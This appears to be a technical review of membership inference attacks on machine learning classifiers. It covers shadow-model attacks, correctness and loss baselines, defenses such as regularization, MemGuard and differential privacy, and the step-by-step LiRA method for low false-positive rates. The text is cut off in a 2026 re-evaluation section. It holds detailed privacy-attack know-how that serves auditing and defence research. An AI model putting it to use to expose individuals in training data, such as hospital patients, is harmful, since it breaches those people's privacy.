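Salem and colleagues trained shadow models on data unrelated to the target's. When they attacked a CIFAR-100 image classifier using a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.93. With CIFAR-100 shadow data, both were 0.95. To see why this worked, they plotted each record's three highest output probabilities in two dimensions. Members from the two datasets clustered together, and roughly the same boundary separated them from the non-members.

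The attack did not transfer between handwritten digits and shopping records in 10 classes, and the plot for that pair of datasets showed no clear clusters of members and non-members. The attack may have failed because the models leaked little, rather than because they leaked in different ways.

This evidence does not cover the per-class version of the attack. Salem and colleagues could transfer only their single classifier, because a classifier trained for one class, such as newsgroup posts about hockey, has no matching class in a dataset of animal photographs. Their CIFAR-100 target was also extremely overfitted, which probably left a wide gap between members and non-members and made the exact boundary matter less.

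*Membership-Doctor* (2022) also found that neural attack classifiers tolerate mismatches. Its attack on an image classifier scored 0.954 when the target and shadow models had the same architecture and 0.947 when their architectures differed. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) used a stricter test, measuring LiRA's precision at an FPR of 0.1%, and again found that large differences in architecture can weaken the attack significantly.

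Transfer can also fail because the target's owner has deliberately changed the outputs. The MemGuard defence adds noise to each prediction vector to make an attack classifier output exactly 0.5. On a model trained on location data, it reduced the accuracy of the best neural attack from 81.1% to 50.1%, close to random guessing. However, Song and Mittal showed that an attacker who only checked whether the predicted class was correct still scored 68.7%, the same as without the defence, because MemGuard's noise doesn't change the predicted class.

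Most of the neural attacks in the original MemGuard evaluation did not account for the defence, so their classifiers were trained on outputs unlike those they were tested on. Song and Mittal recommend training the shadow models with the same defence as the target. Without that step, an attack accuracy near 50% may mean only that the classifier did not transfer to the target's outputs.

### Synthetic records and high confidence

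The search that synthesizes shadow data keeps only records that the target classifies with high confidence, so the attack classifier might learn that high confidence means "in". It would then label every easy record "in", whether or not the target had trained on it.

Shokri and colleagues reply that the "in" and "out" records are both selected for high confidence. The attacker synthesizes records that the target model classifies confidently, then trains a shadow model on some of them (the "in" records) and holds out the rest (the "out" records). Since both groups passed the same selection, the classifier has to learn what they call "a much subtler task", which is to separate confidently classified training records from other confidently classified records.

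This reply is right about the labels. Also, the synthetic records are selected using the target's confidence, whereas the rows contain the shadow model's output, and the shadow model may have much lower confidence on a synthetic record it did not train on. However, the boundary between synthetic "in" and "out" records may not be the right one for real people's records, and the attack's low recall with synthesized shopping records suggests that it did not carry over well.

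### One rule for every record in a class

Even with perfect shadow data, the attack treats all records of a class alike. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, express this by reducing the shadow-model attack to a simple rule: call a record a member if

loss ≤ c(y).

Here the loss is −log of the probability that the target model assigns to the true class y, and c(y) is a threshold calculated from the shadow models' outputs. The threshold depends only on the record's class. The 2017 classifiers are more flexible because they use the whole prediction vector, but they still give the same answer for any two records with the same class and vector.

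Suppose two patients both need the high dose, and the high-dose attack classifier uses the threshold of 0.60 from the invented example. The first patient is a textbook case, and any competent model gives the high dose a probability of 0.90 if it has not trained on the patient's record and 0.95 if it has. The second has an unusual combination of symptoms, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.15 and 0.50. The attack always calls the first patient a member and the second a non-member, so its answer does not reveal whether either record was in the training data. However, training raises the second patient's probability substantially, and an attacker who knew what to expect for that patient could detect the increase.

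The shadow models may already have produced the information needed to do this. If some were trained on the unusual patient's record and others were not, their outputs show the probabilities for both cases. The 2017 procedure discards the link between patients and outputs, because its rows do not record which patient each vector came from. LiRA keeps that link and models each record's scores separately.

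## The accuracy reported in 2017 and how to read it

The 2017 attack applies one rule to every record in a class, yet it was correct about 96% of the time against one of its targets. Against several others it barely beat guessing. The results are easy to misread because the paper often reports precision but calls it accuracy, and because a much simpler attack would have achieved some of the same success.

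### The targets and the results

Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained with Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, as well as neural networks they trained themselves. They used the shopping records, Texas hospital stays, locations and CIFAR images, along with two other datasets, MNIST and Adult. Models trained on those two leaked very little. MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Adult contains 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

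The Texas model predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone, using details such as the diagnosis, age and length of stay. The shopping and location records had no classes to predict, so the researchers created some by clustering similar records. They sorted the shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 groups, giving five tasks from the same data.

Every test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would have a precision of 0.5. The table shows the results for the models that Google trained.

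| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |
| Locations (30 classes) | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
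| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Adult | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |

For the 100-class purchase data, the researchers also trained two models on Amazon ML with the same 10,000 records. One used Amazon's default settings, with at most 10 passes over the data. The other allowed 100 passes and used stronger regularization. Precision varied between classes, so the table below gives it for the median class and the classes at the 75th and 90th percentiles. Recall was close to 1 for all three models.

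| Platform | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Median precision | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Amazon, default | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Amazon, 100 passes | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The researchers trained a neural network on the same records. It had a training accuracy of 0.830 and a test accuracy of 0.670, and it leaked less membership information than Google's model.

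The CIFAR targets were also the researchers' own networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack's median precision was 0.78 when the target had trained on 2,500 images, 0.74 with 5,000, 0.72 with 10,000 and 0.71 with 15,000. On CIFAR-100, it was 1 with 4,600 and 10,520 images, 0.98 with 19,920 and 0.97 with 29,540. Recall was almost 1 throughout. However, even with the most training data, the CIFAR-10 model classified only 60% of new images correctly and the CIFAR-100 model only 20%, so the near-perfect precision was measured on a model that few people would have used.

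### Precision under the name of accuracy

The paper's introduction gives a "median accuracy of 94% and 74%" for the attacks on Google's and Amazon's purchase models, and an accuracy of 90% against Google's models when the shadow data is fully synthetic. All three numbers are precisions. The first two are the medians in the table above, and the third is the overall precision of 0.896 from the attack that used records synthesized by querying the target. Shokri and colleagues describe precision and recall as their standard metrics for "attack accuracy", so they were using "accuracy" loosely, but a reader who takes it to mean the share of correct answers will be misled.

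The share of correct answers can be worked out from precision and recall. When half the test records are members,

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

and

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2.

With real shopping records as shadow data, precision was 0.935 and recall was 0.994. The FPR was therefore 0.994 × 0.065 / 0.935, or about 6.9%, and the balanced accuracy was about 96%. The next table gives the same measures for the other sources of shadow data. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures, not reported in the paper.

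| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | FPR (calculated) | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 6.9% | 96% |
| Marginal distributions | 0.795 | 0.991 | 25.6% | 87% |
| Synthesis by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 | 6.1% | 73% |

The formula can be checked against the paper's experiments on defenses, where Shokri and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall together. It reproduces all of their accuracy figures to within about one percentage point. For example, the attack on an undefended Texas model had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.95. For these values the formula gives 83%, which matches the reported accuracy.

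Converting the results to balanced accuracy changes how the three sources of shadow data compare. With synthesized records, the attack's precision was 0.896, nearly as high as with real records and much higher than with marginal distributions. But its balanced accuracy was by far the lowest of the three, because it missed almost half of the members. The 90% reported for an attacker with no data therefore corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 73%.

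The Amazon headline figure of 74%, by contrast, is too low. If recall is taken as 1, a precision of 0.74 implies an FPR of about 35% and a balanced accuracy of about 82%, eight points above the headline. The introduction gives "over 70% accuracy" for Texas hospital stays. Half of the classes had a precision above 0.7, but the overall precision was 0.657. At that precision, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 74% even if the attack finds every member.

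Precision is still a useful measure for someone who wants to expose a few people, because they care more about whether the accusations are right than about how many members the attack misses. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) argues for this reason that precision suits membership inference and that recall is not relevant. But precision also depends on the share of members among the records tested, so the 2017 figures hold only for an even split.

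### What a much simpler attack would have scored

An attacker could skip the shadow models and call every correctly classified record a member. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018) introduced this correctness rule. It needs one query and no probabilities, so it is a useful baseline for judging what the attack classifiers add.

Its score follows from the target's own accuracy. Take 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of Google's 100-class purchase model. The model classifies 999 of the members and 659 of the non-members correctly, so the rule calls 1,658 records members and is right about 999 of them. In general,

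precision = training accuracy / (training accuracy + test accuracy).

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, give the matching formula for balanced accuracy as (1 + g) / 2, where g is the train-test gap. The gap for this purchase model is 0.34, so the rule would be right 67% of the time.

The table compares the rule's calculated precision with the precision that Shokri and colleagues report for their attack.

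| Google-trained model | Correctness rule (calculated) | 2017 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| MNIST | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 0.536 | 0.550 |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.564 | 0.657 |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 0.591 | 0.860 |
| Locations | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 0.603 | 0.935 |

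For Adult, MNIST and the 2-class purchases, the shadow models and attack classifiers added almost nothing to accuracy. They added a little for the 10- and 20-class purchases, and eight or nine percentage points for locations and hospital stays. They made a large difference only for the 50- and 100-class purchases, where the target's confidence must have revealed far more about membership than whether its prediction was right.

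The rule's precision could have been at most 0.625 in the largest CIFAR-10 experiment and 0.83 in the largest CIFAR-100 experiment, even if the targets had classified all their training images correctly. The attack did better, with median precision of 0.71 and 0.97 respectively. But an attacker with no shadow models could still have reached fairly high precision on CIFAR-100, simply because the target classified new images so poorly.

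Li and colleagues tested the 2017 attack and the rule on the same targets, using 50 shadow models. The table shows their results converted to balanced accuracy. The CIFAR figures are averages over five network architectures.

| Dataset | Train-test gap | Correctness rule | 2017 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.8 points | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 19.0 points | 60.1% | 60.6% |
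| CIFAR-10 | 21.8 points | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 28.0 points | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.8 points | 80.8% | 79.9% |

Here the attack classifiers added at most 2.6 percentage points, and on CIFAR-100 they did slightly worse than the rule. The contrast is greatest on the purchase data, where the 2017 attack had a balanced accuracy of about 96% against Google's model. Li and colleagues trained their purchase model on 20,000 records instead of 10,000, and it classified 79% of new records correctly, compared with 66% for Google's. The strong 2017 result may therefore depend on a particular kind of badly overfitted model.

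Yeom and colleagues also compared the 2017 results with a slightly more informed attack, which classifies a record as a member if the target's loss on it is below the average training loss. The attacker has to know that average, but developers often publish it. On the researchers' own networks, this attack had a precision of 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100. They list the 2017 attack's precision as 0.72 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, both attacks were close to guessing.

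An auditor who reports a result from shadow models should also report the correctness rule's score. If the two scores are close, the result mostly reflects the gap between training and test accuracy, which the model's owner could have measured without an attack.

### Why some models leaked more than others

The paper links leakage to the train-test gap, the number of classes, the amount of training data per class and the type of model. The evidence is clearest for the gap. Across the five purchase tasks, the gap grew from 1.5 to 34 percentage points while the attack's precision rose from 0.505 to 0.935. Within individual models, precision also tended to be higher for classes with larger gaps. Yeom and colleagues proved that the correctness rule's TPR exceeds its FPR by exactly the average gap, so an overfitted classifier always leaks some membership information.

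Shokri and colleagues give two explanations for the effect of the number of classes. A model with many classes has to extract more distinctive features from its training records, so it retains more information about them. It also returns a longer prediction vector, which gives the attacker more information. A model with two classes effectively returns a single number, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The researchers suggest that the attack failed on Adult partly for this reason and partly because the Adult model was hardly overfitted.

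However, the purchase experiments can't separate these effects, because going from 2 classes to 100 both increased the gap and cut the average training data per class from 5,000 records to 100. The comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 at about 200 images per class holds the data per class fixed, but the CIFAR-100 model was still more overfitted.

A better comparison is between the location model and the 50-class purchase model. The location model had a slightly larger gap between training and test accuracy (33 points against 31), but the attack's precision was only 0.678, compared with 0.860 for the purchase model. Something besides the gap must have affected precision. It could be the number of classes, which was 30 for the location model, but the two datasets also differ in size and features.

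The evidence that model type affects leakage comes from the two cloud services. Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap between training and test accuracy leaked more, as expected. Google's model had a smaller gap (34 points, against 47 and 50) but leaked the most. Since all three models were trained on the same records, Shokri and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' type and structure. Under the correctness rule, Google's model would have ranked lowest, with a calculated precision of 0.60, against 0.67 for Amazon's default model and 0.66 for its other model.

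The researchers did not know what kind of model either service used. According to AWS's documentation page *Learning Algorithm*, Amazon ML uses multinomial logistic regression for its multiclass models. Such a model computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. It has no hidden layers, which limits how closely it can fit an individual record and could explain why Amazon's models leaked less.

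Google shut its service down on April 30, 2018, so researchers can no longer find out why its models leaked so much. Salem and colleagues tested the service before it closed, using a simplified attack with one shadow model. On the 100-class purchase data, the attack had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89, a balanced accuracy of about 90%, which supports the finding that Google's models leaked heavily. On the location data, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.86, a balanced accuracy of 88%. The 2017 attack reached about 76% on the location data, so the 2017 figures are not an upper limit on what the models revealed.

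Later studies also found that the gap predicts attack success well but not completely. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* found a strong correlation between the gap and attack accuracy across datasets, models and training algorithms. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) used a linear fit on the gap to predict LiRA's TPR against different models. The fit had an R² of 0.68, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

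In a more controlled test, Rahmani and colleagues attacked over 1,000 image classifiers that had the same architecture and similar training sets, and measured LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The gap predicted the TPR better than test accuracy did, but the TPR still varied up to tenfold between models with the same gap. In one experiment, a model trained without data augmentation had a gap of 23 points and a TPR of 19.6%. A model trained with mirrored copies of the images had a larger gap, 26 points, but a TPR of only 4.5%.

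A model with a small gap can still leak membership. Yeom and colleagues built a training algorithm designed to do this. For each real record, it uses secret keys to generate a few artificial ones and adds them to the training data. Anyone who has the keys can regenerate the artificial records and check whether the model has learned their labels. On MNIST this identified members with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.99, although the larger networks had a gap of less than two points. An honest developer would not train a model this way, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what is common. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to ordinary audits. It reports that models which are not overfitted can still expose some of their training records, often outliers in their class.

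### Attempts to reduce the leakage

Shokri and colleagues tested four ways to protect a model. Three change only the output, by returning fewer probabilities, rounding them, or raising the temperature to make them more even. The fourth, L2 regularization, changes the training by adding λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The target models were local neural networks trained on the 100-class purchase data and the Texas hospital stays. The attack figures in this table are true accuracies.

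| Defense | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Texas: test accuracy | Texas: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top 3 probabilities | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top probability | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Rounding to 3 digits | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Rounding to 1 digit | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
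| Temperature 5 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Temperature 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| L2, λ = 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| L2, λ = 0.0005 | not reported | not reported | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L2, λ = 0.005 | not reported | not reported | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| L2, λ = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not reported | not reported |

Hiding most of the prediction vector barely reduced the attack's accuracy. On the purchase data, the attack was still right 89% of the time when the target returned only its predicted label and that label's probability. Removing the probability cut accuracy to 66%, about what the correctness rule would achieve, so the probability accounted for most of the attack's advantage over guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that, because the correctness rule uses only the label, no defense can fully protect a model if it leaves a gap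 between training and test accuracy, even if it defeats some particular attack.

Rounding to one digit also did little, even though it turns both 0.96 and 0.99 into 1.0. With temperature, the model divides its logits by a number t before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the hospital's model has logits of 1, 5 and 1 for the low, medium and high doses. The medium dose gets a probability of 0.96 at the normal temperature of 1, 0.53 at a temperature of 5, and 0.38 at 20.

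Dividing a model's logits by a high temperature t makes its predictions look much less certain but preserves the information in them. The difference between the logarithms of two output probabilities equals the difference between their logits divided by t, so an attacker who knows t can recover the original probabilities exactly, unless the model also rounds its output. The drop in attack accuracy from 0.92 to 0.84 at a temperature of 20 therefore reflects how well the attack classifiers handled the altered probabilities, and a better attack could reverse it.

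Of the four defenses, only L2 regularization could also improve the target model's accuracy. With λ at 0.001, the purchase model's test accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.72 while attack accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.77. The Texas model's test accuracy rose by one percentage point, and attack accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Stronger regularization brought attack accuracy close to random guessing but made the models less accurate, especially the Texas one, whose test accuracy dropped to 0.35. Moderate regularization improved both privacy and accuracy because the undefended models were so overfitted.

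Khalil and colleagues used simple attacks based on loss and entropy and found a similar pattern on a purchase model that was much better before any defense. Its test accuracy was 87.5% and the attack's AUC was 0.573. With regularization at λ = 0.001, the test accuracy was 88.4% and the AUC was 0.522. At λ = 0.005, they were 76.2% and 0.509. The initial leakage was lower than in 2017, and regularization removed most of it.

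Shokri and colleagues also discuss differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the resulting model, but they did not test it. Smaller values of its parameter ε give more protection. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most e^ε − 1. For an ε of 0.1 that is about 0.11, a strong guarantee, but once ε passes 0.69 the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the attack. In practice, models often protect their training data better than the bound guarantees. Khalil and colleagues trained their purchase model with an ε of 2.38 and got an AUC of 0.504, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This lowered the model's test accuracy to 61.2%, far below the 76.2% of the most heavily regularized model, which leaked only slightly more.

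They also tested label smoothing, which trains a model toward softened targets instead of a probability of 1 for the correct class. Smoothing raised the purchase model's test accuracy by a point, but it also increased leakage, raising the AUC from 0.573 to 0.594. This happened even though smoothing discourages the high confidence on members that the 2017 attack exploits. Khalil and colleagues suggest that smoothing leaves a recognizable pattern in the model's predictions for its training records.

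## Testing the attack at low false-positive rates

The 2017 results, like balanced accuracy and AUC, are averages over all the records tested. Carlini and colleagues object that an average can't show whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence.

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known group that makes up 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Attack A's average accuracy is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, so the two attacks have the same balanced accuracy. With 100,000 users, however, attack A exposes 100 people with certainty and attack B exposes nobody. The AUC doesn't show the difference either. They put attack A's AUC at about 51%, but it works out at about 50.05%, barely above guessing.

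Something similar happens with a real attack. Yeom and colleagues' loss attack calls a record a member when the target model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test accuracy of 92%, its balanced accuracy was 60%. Carlini and colleagues then looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most confident of membership. Only 48% of these were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack could therefore confidently identify some non-members but no members, a difference hidden by its average score.

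### When few candidates are members

False positives lower precision more when members are rare. On real shopping records, the 2017 attack had a recall of 0.994 and an FPR of about 6.9%. Suppose someone runs it on 10,000 shoppers, of whom 100 were in the training data. The attack finds 99 of the 100 members but also flags about 683 of the 9,900 non-members, so its precision is 99 / 782, or about 13%. Its precision was 93.5% on the original test set, where half the records were members. To reach 95% precision with the same recall, the attack would need an FPR of about 0.05%, 130 times lower.

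*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes the same kind of correction to the 2017 attack's best image result. The attack's precision on CIFAR-100 falls from 97% to 78% if one candidate in ten is a member.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic scales, because linear scales squeeze the low-FPR region against the left edge. Readers can calculate the precision from the TPR and FPR for any share of members they think realistic.

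This test needs many non-members. With 25,000 of them, an FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false positives, and an FPR of 0.001% in practice allows none. An auditor with only 500 non-members can't measure an FPR of 0.1%, since a single false positive amounts to 0.2%.

### The 2017 attack under this test

Carlini and colleagues re-ran the 2017 attack with 256 shadow models. Its balanced accuracy was 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.4% and 78.0% for the loss attack, which needs no shadow models. At an FPR of 0.1%, the 2017 attack's TPR was only 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100; random guessing would give 0.1% on either dataset. At an FPR of 0.001%, the attack found essentially no members.

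The re-run differed from the original in ways that could have helped or hurt the attack. Each shadow model trained on a random half of the whole dataset, so its training data partly overlapped with the target's, which favors the attack. But the targets were much less overfitted than those of 2017, which makes the attack harder. The re-run also used a single attack network that received the logits and the class label, instead of a separate classifier for each class.

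Using a separate classifier for each class would probably not have improved the attack at low false-positive rates. When Carlini and colleagues gave each class its own threshold, the AUC rose by 2% on the CIFAR datasets but the TPR at low FPRs did not improve. Every class has easy non-members, like the textbook patient whose dose any competent model predicts with confidence, and these are the attack's most confident mistakes.

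### Comparing each record with its own baseline

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, correct for easy records by subtracting the score that other models give:

calibrated score = target's score − average score of models not trained on the record.

The score can be the logarithm of the true-class probability. Suppose both high-dose patients from the earlier example were in the training data. For the textbook patient, the target gives a probability of 0.95 and other models give 0.90, so the calibrated score is 0.05. For the unusual patient, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.15, so the score is 1.20. The unusual patient now looks far more like a member, although the target assigns a lower probability to that patient's dose.

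On CIFAR-10, calibration raised the loss attack's AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered its accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7%, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that there is no loss of accuracy.

The idea has a theoretical basis in earlier work by Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*. They assume that training is random and produces a given set of parameters with a probability proportional to e^(−total training loss / T), where T measures the randomness. For a record z, and given the other training records, it follows that

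P(member) = σ( (τ(z) − loss(z)) / T + log(λ / (1 − λ)) ).

Here λ is the share of candidates who are members, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), and τ(z) is roughly the loss to expect on z from a model that did not train on it. If the target's loss equals τ(z), the formula gives λ, so the attacker has learned nothing. With a base rate λ of 1% and T at 1, the last term is −4.6, so the loss must be 4.6 below τ(z) for the record to have a 50% chance of being a member.

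To estimate τ(z), Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 30 shadow models, each on half of 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, so that about 15 had trained on any given image and 15 had not. For each image, they chose the threshold that best separated the two groups. This gave an accuracy of 77.6%, against 77.1% with one threshold for all images, and they used the single threshold in their next experiment. But accuracy did not reflect most of the method's value. When Carlini and colleagues tested the same record-level method at an FPR of 0.1%, it found 1.7% of CIFAR-10 members, while a single loss threshold found none.

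In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) targeted only unusual records. Their attack selects these records, trains reference models without them, and tests whether the target's output on each record deviates from the reference models' outputs. It selected 16 of 20,000 MNIST images and inferred their membership with 93% precision in about 74% of the models tested. The models were not overfitted, and the 2017 attack had done barely better than guessing on MNIST.

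Subtracting an average is still a crude correction. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* shows that it raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high losses, which the uncalibrated attack would have classified correctly. The subtraction also doesn't adjust for how much scores vary between models. A score 3 points above the average is strong evidence of membership if other models' scores are rarely more than 1 point from the average, but weak evidence if they are often 3 points away.

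### How LiRA works

LiRA estimates the variation as well as the average. In its online version, the attack goes as follows.

1. Train N shadow models on random subsets of the data, chosen so that each record is in half of the training sets. For any one record, half of the models are IN models, which trained on it, and half are OUT models, which did not.
2. Query every shadow model with the record, and note the probability p that it gives to the true class.
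3. Convert each probability with the logit function, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the IN models' scores and another to the OUT models' scores. This takes two means and two variances.
5. Query the target with the record and convert its probability in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the IN curve at the target's score by the height of the OUT curve. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, call the record a member.

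The same N shadow models serve for every record, because each record splits them into IN and OUT models differently.

Step 3 applies the logit function because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 and don't follow a bell curve. The function spreads them out, so 0.99 becomes 4.6, 0.999 becomes 6.9 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. If the computer rounds a probability p to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the wrong classes instead of computing 1 − p. This sum requires the whole prediction vector.

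LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same FPR has a higher TPR when the two distributions are known. It only approximates this optimal test, since it reduces each model to a single score per record and assumes that the scores follow normal distributions.

Fitting curves also lets the attack use a limited number of models to estimate how rare a score is. Ye and colleagues' attack instead counts the OUT models that fit the record as well as the target does. With 256 shadow models, it can't target an FPR below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

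The offline version trains all its shadow models before the attacker knows which records to test, so it has only OUT models. It calculates

Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > φ(p)],

where Z follows the OUT curve and p is the target's probability for the true class. A value near 1 means that a model which had not trained on the record would rarely be this confident.

Here are two invented records, one hard to classify and one easy. All the scores are logits.

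| | IN mean (s.d.) | OUT mean (s.d.) | Target's score | Likelihood ratio | Offline Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard record | 6 (1) | 2 (1.5) | 5 | 6.7 | 0.98 |
| Easy record | 8 (1) | 7.5 (1) | 8 | 1.1 | 0.69 |

For the hard record, the target's score is one standard deviation below the IN mean and two above the OUT mean, so the likelihood ratio is (e^(−0.5) / 1) / (e^(−2) / 1.5), or about 6.7. For the easy record, it is 1 / e^(−0.125), or about 1.1. An attack with one threshold per class would rank the easy record as the likelier member because its raw score is higher. LiRA ranks the hard record first because the easy record's ratio is close to 1 and so gives almost no evidence about membership.

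A ratio of 6.7 is still modest evidence. Multiplying it by the odds of membership before the attack gives the odds afterwards. If half of the candidates are members, the hard record has an 87% chance of being a member. If 1% are, the chance is about 6%, and the attacker would need a ratio of about 1,900 to be 95% sure.

### LiRA's results

The next table compares the attacks as Carlini and colleagues ran them, with up to 256 shadow models. "Record threshold" is the method of Sablayrolles and colleagues, "outlier test" that of Long and colleagues, and "calibrated loss" that of Watson and colleagues.

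| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2017 attack | 59.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Outlier test | 53.5% | 54.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Record threshold | 56.3% | 69.1% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Calibrated loss | 59.1% | 70.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| LiRA (online) | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

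The outlier test has the worst balanced accuracy in the table, yet it finds more members at a low FPR than the loss attack or the 2017 attack. LiRA leads on every measure but needs many shadow models to do so, and some newer attacks beat it when the attacker can train only a few.

At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA still identified 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. When members are rare, the stricter setting gives much higher precision. If 1% of candidates are members, LiRA's precision on CIFAR-10 is about 46% at an FPR of 0.1% and about 96% at 0.001%.

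Carlini and colleagues also built LiRA up from the loss attack one step at a time. The figures are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Step added | Online, CIFAR-10 | Online, CIFAR-100 | Offline, CIFAR-10 | Offline, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Record-level thresholds | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Logit scaling | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 14.7% |
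| Gaussian likelihood | 5.6% | 24.1% | 4.7% | 18.9% |
| Several queries per image | 8.4% | 27.6% | 7.1% | 22.3% |

Record-level thresholds are the essential step. Without them, logit scaling and extra queries together raised the TPR to only 0.1%, no better than guessing. Logit scaling can weaken the online attack, as it did on CIFAR-100, until the attack adds the Gaussian step, which benefits from the scaling. The last step queries the target model with flipped and shifted copies of the image, since the model probably trained on such copies too. Most of the benefit of this step comes from one flipped copy.

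The offline attack lets an outsider test new records without training new models, and its true-positive rate is at most 20% lower than the online attack's.

LiRA also shows which records are most exposed. Carlini and colleagues measure the distance between a record's two curves as |IN mean − OUT mean| / (IN s.d. + OUT s.d.). This distance is 1.6 for the hard record above, 0.25 for the easy one, and close to 0 for most CIFAR-10 images. When they added 1,000 images with random wrong labels to the training data, the distances for those images were much larger, because a model is unlikely to predict a wrong label unless it has trained on it.

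Carlini and colleagues found pairs of CIFAR-10 models with identical train-test gaps in which one model was 100 times more vulnerable than the other at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that evaluations of LiRA, including the original one, made it look more dangerous than it is. They make four criticisms:

- The target models were overconfident about their training data, even when their train-test gap looked small.
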